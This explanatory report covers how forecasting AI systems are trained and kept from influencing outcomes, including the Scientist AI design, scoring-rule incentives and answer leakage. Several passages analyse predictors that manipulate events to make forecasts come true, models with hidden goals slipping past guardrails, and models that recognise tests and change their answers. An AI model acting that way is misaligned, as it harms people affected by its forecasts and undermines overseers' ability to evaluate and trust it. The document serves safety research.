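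Oesterheld and colleagues later extended the point to scoring rules. A search over training methods that ranks them by total score would favour methods that produce performatively optimal reports. In the drift example, suppose a company tries two models on 17,000 independent questions each, an honest one that always reports 0.8 and a dishonest one that always reports 0.9. The dishonest model has an expected advantage of only 0.006 a question, but it would score higher in about 98% of such comparisons. If the company instead compared both models on about 260 old events that neither had influenced, with the same 80% frequency, the honest one would score higher about as often.

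### The Scientist AI predictor

Bengio and colleagues include these precautions in the Scientist AI design, which they described in July 2026. A *predictor* estimates probabilities, and a separate program decides what to publish.

The predictor learns from a fixed dataset. Before training, software labels each record as either an observed fact or a statement someone made. A company's announcement that its product is safe would enter the data as "the company said this on that date", and the product's safety would remain an open question. This labeling is meant to stop the predictor from learning to imitate what people say, including the goals they express.

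The training target is a *Bayesian posterior*. The designers start with a broad prior over possible causal explanations of the world, then give more weight to those that explain the data better. The prior and the data determine one correct probability for each question, and the training loss is zero only if the predictor gives all of these probabilities. The probabilities may be wrong about the world if the data are poor, but they don't depend on any preference about the future.

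The central rule, *consequence-invariant training*, is that no update or selection step may favour a predictor because of what its published answers bring about. This includes good consequences, such as preventing accidents. The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences. It loses points if its forecast of a bank run is wrong, but not because the forecast would cause one.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version. If the prior treats two futures as equivalent, swapping them should not change how training treats a predictor. They illustrate this with a point that moves one step left or right at a time. Its chance of moving right equals the published forecast, provided the forecast lies between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is therefore accurate, so a predictor could drive the point towards +10 without error by publishing 75% when the point is left of +10 and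 25% when it is to the right.

A predictor that treats left and right alike cannot drive the point towards +10, because any pull towards +10 must come with a mirror-image pull towards −10. It could still drive the point towards zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say the strength of the protection depends on how many symmetries exist, which they do not analyse. They prove that the Bayesian posterior has the property. A predictor still in training generally won't have it, so they require it only of the training process.

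### Choosing what to publish

The predictor treats publication as an *intervention*, an action on the world from outside. In effect, it estimates the response function f, which gives, for example, the probability of a bank run if the system publishes 10%. No training signal flows back through the published number, so training doesn't reward the predictor for the publication of one forecast over another.

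The outer program, which Bengio and colleagues call a scaffold, uses these answers to look for fixed points. In the bank example, it would find 10%, 60% and 90%. It must then choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. If the criterion is the lowest predicted chance of harm, it publishes 10%. If no fixed point exists, it can publish the forecast with the smallest error. For the hospital, that is 20%, which is ten points too high.

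The program also contains a *guardrail*. Before publishing an answer, it has the predictor estimate how much the answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm compared with giving no answer. It withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set limit. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so if the chance of a bank run is 30% without a forecast and 90% after a forecast of 90%, publication raises the log-odds by 3.04. The guardrail assumes that silence is safe, which may not be true if depositors see a missing forecast as a bad sign.

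The design therefore still involves choices about the future, but it moves them from the predictor, where they would be hidden, into a program whose rules people can read.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

A perfectly trained predictor would match the posterior, but real training stops short of that. Bengio and colleagues ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor along the way. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm, compared with never answering, by more than a limit the designers choose. The probabilities in this test come from the posterior, so the test leaves out dangers that the data give no reason to expect.

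They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands with similar training loss and define two quantities. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the predictors come from random initialisation, before training. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. Then

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The bound holds because the initial dangerous share within each band is at most R, and training multiplies it by at most C. The share after training is therefore at most C × R in every band, and so is the average over the bands. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training raises the share at most 1,000 times, the probability is at most one in a million. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, the same C gives a limit of 1, which doesn't constrain the probability.

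Bengio and colleagues prove that the inequality holds if a finite C exists. They argue, but do not prove, that C and R are both small. C should be small, they argue, because training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. R should be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot causes serious harm only if it wrongly approves 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

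They present this number only as an illustration, and it depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence. A predictor with one consistent error, such as treating flattery as harmless, could approve all 10,000 messages. If one predictor in 100,000 had that error, R would be at least 0.00001. They concede in their appendix that the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions in which predictors can vary widely without changing their loss.

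Even with a perfect predictor, the bound also depends on the guardrail working over a whole series of answers. An answer that raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01 may pass its individual check, but if the effects of 500 such answers add up, they raise a risk of one in 10,000 to about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues state the guardrail requirement as a separate assumption that designers must check for each use.

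Nobody can calculate C or R directly for a realistic system. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors among trained models with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that such predictors are rare, but finding none would not confirm it.

Their paper is a specification and reports no implementation. It doesn't include a finished algorithm for labelling the data, and it leaves experiments on the main assumptions to future work. In September, Lu and Bengio (2026) still described Scientist AI in *AI Safety* as a set of design requirements. They write that the design removes the predictor's incentives to manipulate people. This fairly describes the training rule, but the bound leaves some chance that a trained predictor will manipulate people anyway. Bengio is an author of both papers, so the second is not an independent assessment.

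### Datasets that contain earlier predictions

A predictor in use this year will affect some of next year's records. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add those records to a larger dataset for a new training run. That run again treats every record as fixed, so a predictor's own training does not reward it for shaping later data.

Several training runs in a row still form a retraining loop, with the weaknesses described above. In the bank example, a loop that starts just above 60% can end with a forecast of 90% and a probable panic, although no run rewarded that result. Scientist AI has a partial defence, because the predictor also estimates what would follow from forecasts that nobody has published. But if the newspaper has only published forecasts near 90%, its records contain no direct evidence about the effect of publishing 10%. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial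 cases in which predictions influence outcomes, and adding the results to the data. It is not yet known whether lessons from such cases would carry over to a bank run.

The ban on selecting by consequences is also hard to enforce across runs. Bengio and colleagues forbid developers to choose between saved versions of a model (*checkpoints*) by their errors after deployment, and require measures based on the fixed dataset instead. Developers therefore give up the most natural test of a forecasting product. Even a developer that follows the rule has to decide which design to develop further. If it keeps the one with the best public record, or customers move to the company with the best record, the result is the same selection as in population-based training, only slower. Scoring only answers that nobody read, as in the counterfactual oracle, would avoid this problem, but the developer would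 have to withhold some answers from users.

### Goals that arise inside the model

A training method that doesn't reward influence can still produce a model that seeks it. As with the hospital's old records, a model that ignores its influence and one that would exploit it can fit data collected before their release equally well. Rubi and Johannes add that a model that would try to make its past forecasts come true, given the chance, can fit that data just as well.

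They give one reason to expect training to produce the harmless kind of model. Both kinds must estimate probabilities, but the one that maximises its score must also calculate what to report. This extra calculation brings no benefit in training, so a learning process that favours simpler solutions may leave it out. They regard this as a reason for hope, but know of no way to guarantee that outcome.

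In reply to a similar objection, Bengio and colleagues argue that a model with a hidden goal must still get its answers past the guardrail. To do so, it has to underestimate harm consistently over many questions, which raises its training loss. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, and a companion model has to put the assumptions behind a prediction into words. They accept that a model might hold beliefs it can't put into words, which these explanations would miss.

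The reply is strongest for questions that the data can check and weaker for questions about what would happen if other forecasts were published, on which the choice of fixed point depends. A model with the goal of causing a bank run could report that a forecast of 10% would itself alarm depositors and that only 90% would prove accurate. The program would then publish 90% unless the guardrail, which relies on the same model's estimates, stopped it. If the run followed, the records would agree with the forecast.

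### Several accurate forecasts

Retraining, small gradient steps and no-regret learning all remove the reward for choosing one fixed point over another, but none of them ensures that the predictor reaches a good one. In the bank example, the starting forecast determines which fixed point it reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than a predictor that selects the fixed point with the best score, because an arbitrary choice is not directed at a goal. But an arbitrary choice can still lead to a panic, which harms the bank's depositors as much as a deliberately chosen one would.

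Scientist AI chooses between fixed points openly, but someone still has to write the criteria. A criterion such as "Prefer the forecast with the lower risk of a bank run" is easy to state and defend. But a share price forecast may have one fixed point that benefits buyers and another that benefits sellers. A rule about harm doesn't settle that case, and whoever writes the tie-breaking rule can move the price.

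## Language models trained on forecasting questions, and models that recognise tests

Scientist AI is still a specification, but developers already use proper scoring rules to train ordinary language models to forecast. The model answers thousands of questions about real events, and the training algorithm rewards it according to what happened. Nearly all of these questions are short-term and have clear answers. People also want forecasts about the distant future, or about matters nobody can ever check.

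### From a question to a reward

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, describe a typical procedure:

1. The developer chooses an event whose outcome is already known, and a cut-off date before that outcome.
2. The model reads the question and some news from before the cut-off date, reasons in writing and states a probability.
3. A separate program, which can read later news but can't see the forecast, decides whether the event happened.
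4. A proper rule turns the probability and the outcome into a reward, and training makes reasoning that scored well more likely.

The model usually answers each question several times. A popular algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference is the answer's *advantage*. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

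Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model gives four different forecasts. The table shows each forecast's advantage under the Brier score.

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average advantage | Average after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.115 | 0.185 | −0.025 | −0.64 |
| 0.6 | −0.025 | 0.075 | 0.005 | −0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.045 | −0.055 | 0.015 | 0.29 |
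| 0.8 | 0.095 | −0.205 | 0.005 | 0.42 |

Subtracting the group average from each reward leaves the honest forecast of 0.7 with the largest advantage on average. But the original version of GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and the forecast of 0.8 then has the largest average advantage.

The standard deviation is 0.146 if the event doesn't happen and 0.079 if it does, so the division shrinks the penalty for a high forecast more than the reward for one. This is equivalent to weighting the score 1.85 times as heavily when the event happens, which makes 0.81 the best report. As the model's forecasts rise, the two standard deviations move further apart and the exaggeration grows.

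In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this result for any number of outcomes. They also trained models with and without the division. The division made the forecasts too extreme and worsened both the Brier and the logarithmic scores. It barely changed how often the outcome rated most likely occurred, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Several forecasting projects now leave out the division.

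### What the training achieves

Turtel and colleagues used the logarithmic score to train a model with 32 billion parameters on 5,120 questions, then tested it on 293 later questions from Metaculus. Its average Brier score rose from −0.247, barely better than always answering 50%, to −0.179. A model from the same family that was seven times as large but did not have this training scored −0.211.

Ye and colleagues also let their model search for evidence. They trained it on 1,028 events, most of which it forecast at several dates, and tested it on 230 later ones. Its Brier score rose from −0.731 to −0.626. (This version adds up the squared errors for every outcome, and giving all outcomes equal probability would score −0.771.)

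The researchers gave the trained and untrained models the same articles to find out where the gain came from, and the trained model scored about 0.06 better. They also gave a single model the articles each version had found, and the trained version's articles improved its score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities rather than from finding better evidence.

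In Metaculus's summer 2026 comparison, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, but the difference was not statistically significant (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

### Why proper rules train different forecasters

All strictly proper rules have the same ideal report, but training reaches it gradually, and the rules differ in how strongly they pull the model towards it. If an event has probability p and the model reports r, the slope of the expected score is

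(p − r) · G″(r)

where G is the convex function that generates the rule. The first factor always points towards p. The second varies from rule to rule. For the Brier score it is the same everywhere, while for the logarithmic score it is 1/(r(1 − r)), which is much larger near 0 and 1.

In August 2026, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues compared five scoring rules as training rewards in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained the same model, gpt-oss-120b, on 7,076 questions with each rule and tested it on 965 others. One rule was the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(r² + (1 − r)²), where r is the reported probability. Two others came from the beta family, which lets the designer choose the probabilities at which the incentive for accuracy is strongest.

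The table's second and third columns show the pull at reports of 5% and 20%, relative to the same rule's pull at 50%. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

| Reward | Pull at 5% | Pull at 20% | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 5.3 | 1.6 | −0.1653 | −0.513 | 4.3 points |
| Brier | 1 | 1 | −0.1648 | −0.519 | 5.7 points |
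| Spherical | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.1680 | −0.527 | 5.4 points |
| Beta(2,8) | 8.9 | 10.7 | −0.1677 | −0.522 | 4.5 points |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.00001 | 0.04 | −0.1731 | −0.554 | 9.5 points |
| No training | | | −0.1861 | −0.559 | 11.0 points |

The Beta(8,8) reward did worst. A plausible explanation is that this rule hardly corrects low forecasts, and many good forecasts are low because only 28.5% of the test events happened. The experiment doesn't establish this. The researchers used the same training settings for every rule, and some rules might have done better with different settings.

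The Brier and logarithmic rewards performed about equally well. When the researchers repeated the training three times with each, the log-trained models scored slightly better even on the Brier score, −0.1651 against −0.1662. According to a statistical model of the errors, the Brier-trained models still made better use of information about the outcome, while the log-trained ones had less bias and random variation.

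If a model reports 1% and the event happens, it scores −0.98 under the Brier rule and −4.6 under the logarithmic rule, so a few unlikely outcomes can dominate the training signal under the logarithmic rule. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic found that training was more stable with the Brier score and suggested that its limited range might be the reason.

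A proper rule can also discourage guessing. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a model questions such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. The model gives an answer and its confidence q, and its reward is 2q − q² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. Othman and Sandholm designed this rule for advisers. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.0025, barely above the zero for giving no answer. The trained model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. The researchers then added one point for a correct answer, which raises the expected reward for that guess to 0.0525 without changing the best confidence to report. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

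### Which questions get scored

A model can be rewarded for a forecast only if someone can settle the question. Chandak and colleagues had a language model write about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles, but kept only 7% of the questions. The first check rejected 60%, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. Later steps removed questions with numerical answers and kept only one question per article.

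The remaining questions also tend to be short-term. In the comparison of five rules, the forecasts were for 7 to 90 days ahead. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks each evening about events due the next day, such as whether Dallas's highest temperature will be 84–85°F. The system leaves a question unscored if it can't find a reliable result.

Leaving out unclear cases can distort the reward if one outcome is easier to confirm. Suppose a program can confirm 95% of the events that happen, because newspapers report them, but only 60% of the non-events. For an event with a 20% chance, the best report is then

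0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 28%

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues discard questions that their program can't settle with high confidence, and they acknowledge that the automated process may introduce biases.

The choice of dates can have a similar effect. A training recipe in Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* leaves out events that were open across the date separating training from validation questions. This rule is most likely to exclude long-running questions. If the recipe uses the date a question actually closed, it also keeps a long question that closed early because the event happened, but drops the same question if the event is still pending. Early-closing questions create the same imbalance on forecasting platforms.

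### When the answer leaks

With past questions, the developer doesn't have to wait for outcomes, but the model may already have access to the answer. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that resolved questions may appear in the original model's training data. A search tool can also return an article that its publisher updated after the event.

A question may contain its own answer. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues selected did, even though they had told the model writing them to avoid this. A carefully worded question can still reveal some information. Asking who "will be confirmed" as prime minister by a certain date suggests that parliament will confirm somebody.

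A proper rule doesn't penalise the use of leaked answers, because a model that has found the answer and reports 100% is reporting the probability it actually assigns. In the comparison of five rules, the untrained model scored −0.186. If the answers to 11% of the questions had leaked and the model had got all of those right, its score would have risen to about −0.166. That increase is nearly as large as the whole gain from training, but would involve no improvement in forecasting.

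Leaks during training can do more damage, because they teach the model to look for clues that won't exist when it forecasts real future events. Chandak and colleagues trained one model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, and its forecasts got worse. After they removed the leaked answers, training improved the forecasts.

Developers can reduce the risk by using events from after the model's release and fixed archives of dated news. Chandak and colleagues also withheld all articles from the month before each outcome. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gave models Wikipedia pages as they stood on the forecast date. The most reliable test is to ask questions that nobody can answer yet, which means waiting for the results.

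### Questions that nobody can score yet

Suppose training scores only questions that resolve within 90 days, and two models give the same forecasts on all of them. For an event in 2060, one forecasts 10% and the other 60%. Both earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour either model. The 2060 forecast depends on how the model generalises from the scored questions.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no general method can close this gap. They imagine an AI system that reads weather reports and answers questions about them. Its developers can check its answers about temperature, rain and wind, but not about sunshine, which nobody measured. One system might give its own best guess about the sunshine, while another gives the answer that its evaluators would consider correct. Both can earn full marks on everything the developers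 check. According to the theorem, no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to produce the honest system, even if the feedback is always right.

The theorem shows that training can't guarantee an honest system, though it may still produce one. The theorem doesn't establish how often that will happen, and it doesn't cover methods that examine a model's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues say that it also applies to systems such as Scientist AI.

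The evidence on transfer to long-term questions is indirect. Ye and colleagues found that training on several dates per event, instead of one, helped most with early forecasts. The Brier score improved by 0.072 for forecasts more than 14 days ahead and by 0.017 for those within three days. This is encouraging, but a horizon of a few weeks is much shorter than that of a question about 2060.

Chandak and colleagues checked whether their model gave consistent answers to questions about events up to 2028. For example, the probability of two events both happening shouldn't exceed the probability of either. They report that training improved one measure of consistency by 44% and another by 19%. A table in an online article about the model, *OpenForecaster*, gives smaller overall improvements of 15% and 4%. It also shows that training made the model worse at giving a statement and its opposite probabilities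 that add up to 100%.

Consistency is useful because we can measure it without waiting until 2028, but it doesn't show that a forecast is accurate. A model that gives an event a 90% chance and its opposite 10% is consistent even if the true chance is 5%. Chandak and colleagues also found better calibration on general knowledge and science tests, so the training carried over to new subjects. But those tests have known answers, so they don't show what the model does when nobody can check its answers.

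A developer can instead use market prices to reward forecasts on unresolved questions. Levy trained small models to match the current prices of 512 Polymarket questions. A price is less noisy than a single yes-or-no outcome, and it is available immediately. But the model learns to predict the market, including its mistakes. If traders expect dramatic events too soon, as Metaculus members seem to, the reward will teach the model to do the same. This method also doesn't help with questions without an active market.

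### Past outcomes and live forecasts

Training on past questions has an important safety advantage. The outcome is already recorded when the model makes its forecast, so the forecast can't change it and the model can't earn a reward by making the event more predictable. This meets one condition of consequence-invariant training, although the developer could still reintroduce an incentive to influence outcomes by choosing between models based on their public forecasting records.

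With live questions, a forecast can again influence the outcome, because it comes before the event. The risk is small in FutureWorld, because the training loop only has to store the forecasts, not publish them, and no forecast can change tomorrow's temperature in Dallas. The risk would be greater if a company trained on live questions about bank runs while publishing its forecasts. Turtel and colleagues say in *Future-as-Label* that they did not evaluate feedback loops of this kind.

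Much then depends on how the company calculates the advantage. In the earlier drift example, a published report r changes an event's probability to 0.64 + 0.2r. Suppose the model makes eight forecasts, and the company publishes their average and scores all eight against the one real outcome. Each advantage is a forecast's score minus the group's average. This equals seven eighths of the difference between its score and the average of the other seven, so it is a scaled-down version of Hudson's zero-sum payment. The entropy is the same for all eight forecasts, so it cancels out, and if the forecasts are close together, training moves them towards the accurate report of 0.8.

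If the company instead makes one forecast per question and compares its score with the average score on other questions, the entropy doesn't cancel. Training then moves towards the exaggerated report of 0.9, as it does with the policy-gradient method described earlier. When several forecasts are accurate, even the group comparison doesn't ensure that the model settles on a harmless one, and neither does retraining.

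### Recognising a test

People who label data can neglect ordinary items if they recognise the check questions. A language model might likewise forecast carefully on questions that look like a test and less carefully on other questions.

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them. The article adds that a model that notices a test may give the answers evaluators expect, and that unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal the test. More broadly, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the institute's pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

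A model may write that it is probably being tested and still give the answer it would have given otherwise. To show that recognising a test affects the answer, researchers have to change the model's beliefs about the test while keeping the task the same.

Forecasting tests should be easy to recognise. In the comparison of five rules, every question came with the same instructions, a prediction date, detailed rules for settling the answer, a closing date and summaries of dated news articles, and the model had to put its probability between special tags. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a rail strike is likely to disrupt their holiday provides none of this.

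The forecasting studies described here measured accuracy, calibration and consistency. They didn't compare the forecasts a model made when it believed it was being tested with those it made when it believed it wasn't, so they provide no direct evidence of a difference. The better calibration on general knowledge and science tests shows that some of the benefit remains when the format changes, but not whether it remains outside tests.

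A model's forecasts could also be worse in ordinary conversation than in tests even if it never considers whether it is being tested. After training, no answer earns a reward, whether or not it looks like part of a test, and the model relies on habits it formed during training. It may have learned to give careful probabilities in response to one kind of prompt and to be agreeable in conversation.

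Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the same unresolved questions, with the same evidence, in three forms: a standard test, a test with unfamiliar wording, and a realistic request from a user. If only the realistic request produced worse forecasts, unfamiliar wording alone would not explain the difference. Researchers could then add to some of the realistic requests a credible statement that the answer will be scored. If that statement improved the forecasts, the model's belief about being tested would probably be part of the cause.

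Developers can also make scored questions harder to recognise by choosing them at random from users' real requests after the model has answered. They would need permission to use those requests, and many would be too vague to score. Rewriting a vague request as a precise question would make it scorable but also make it look like a test.
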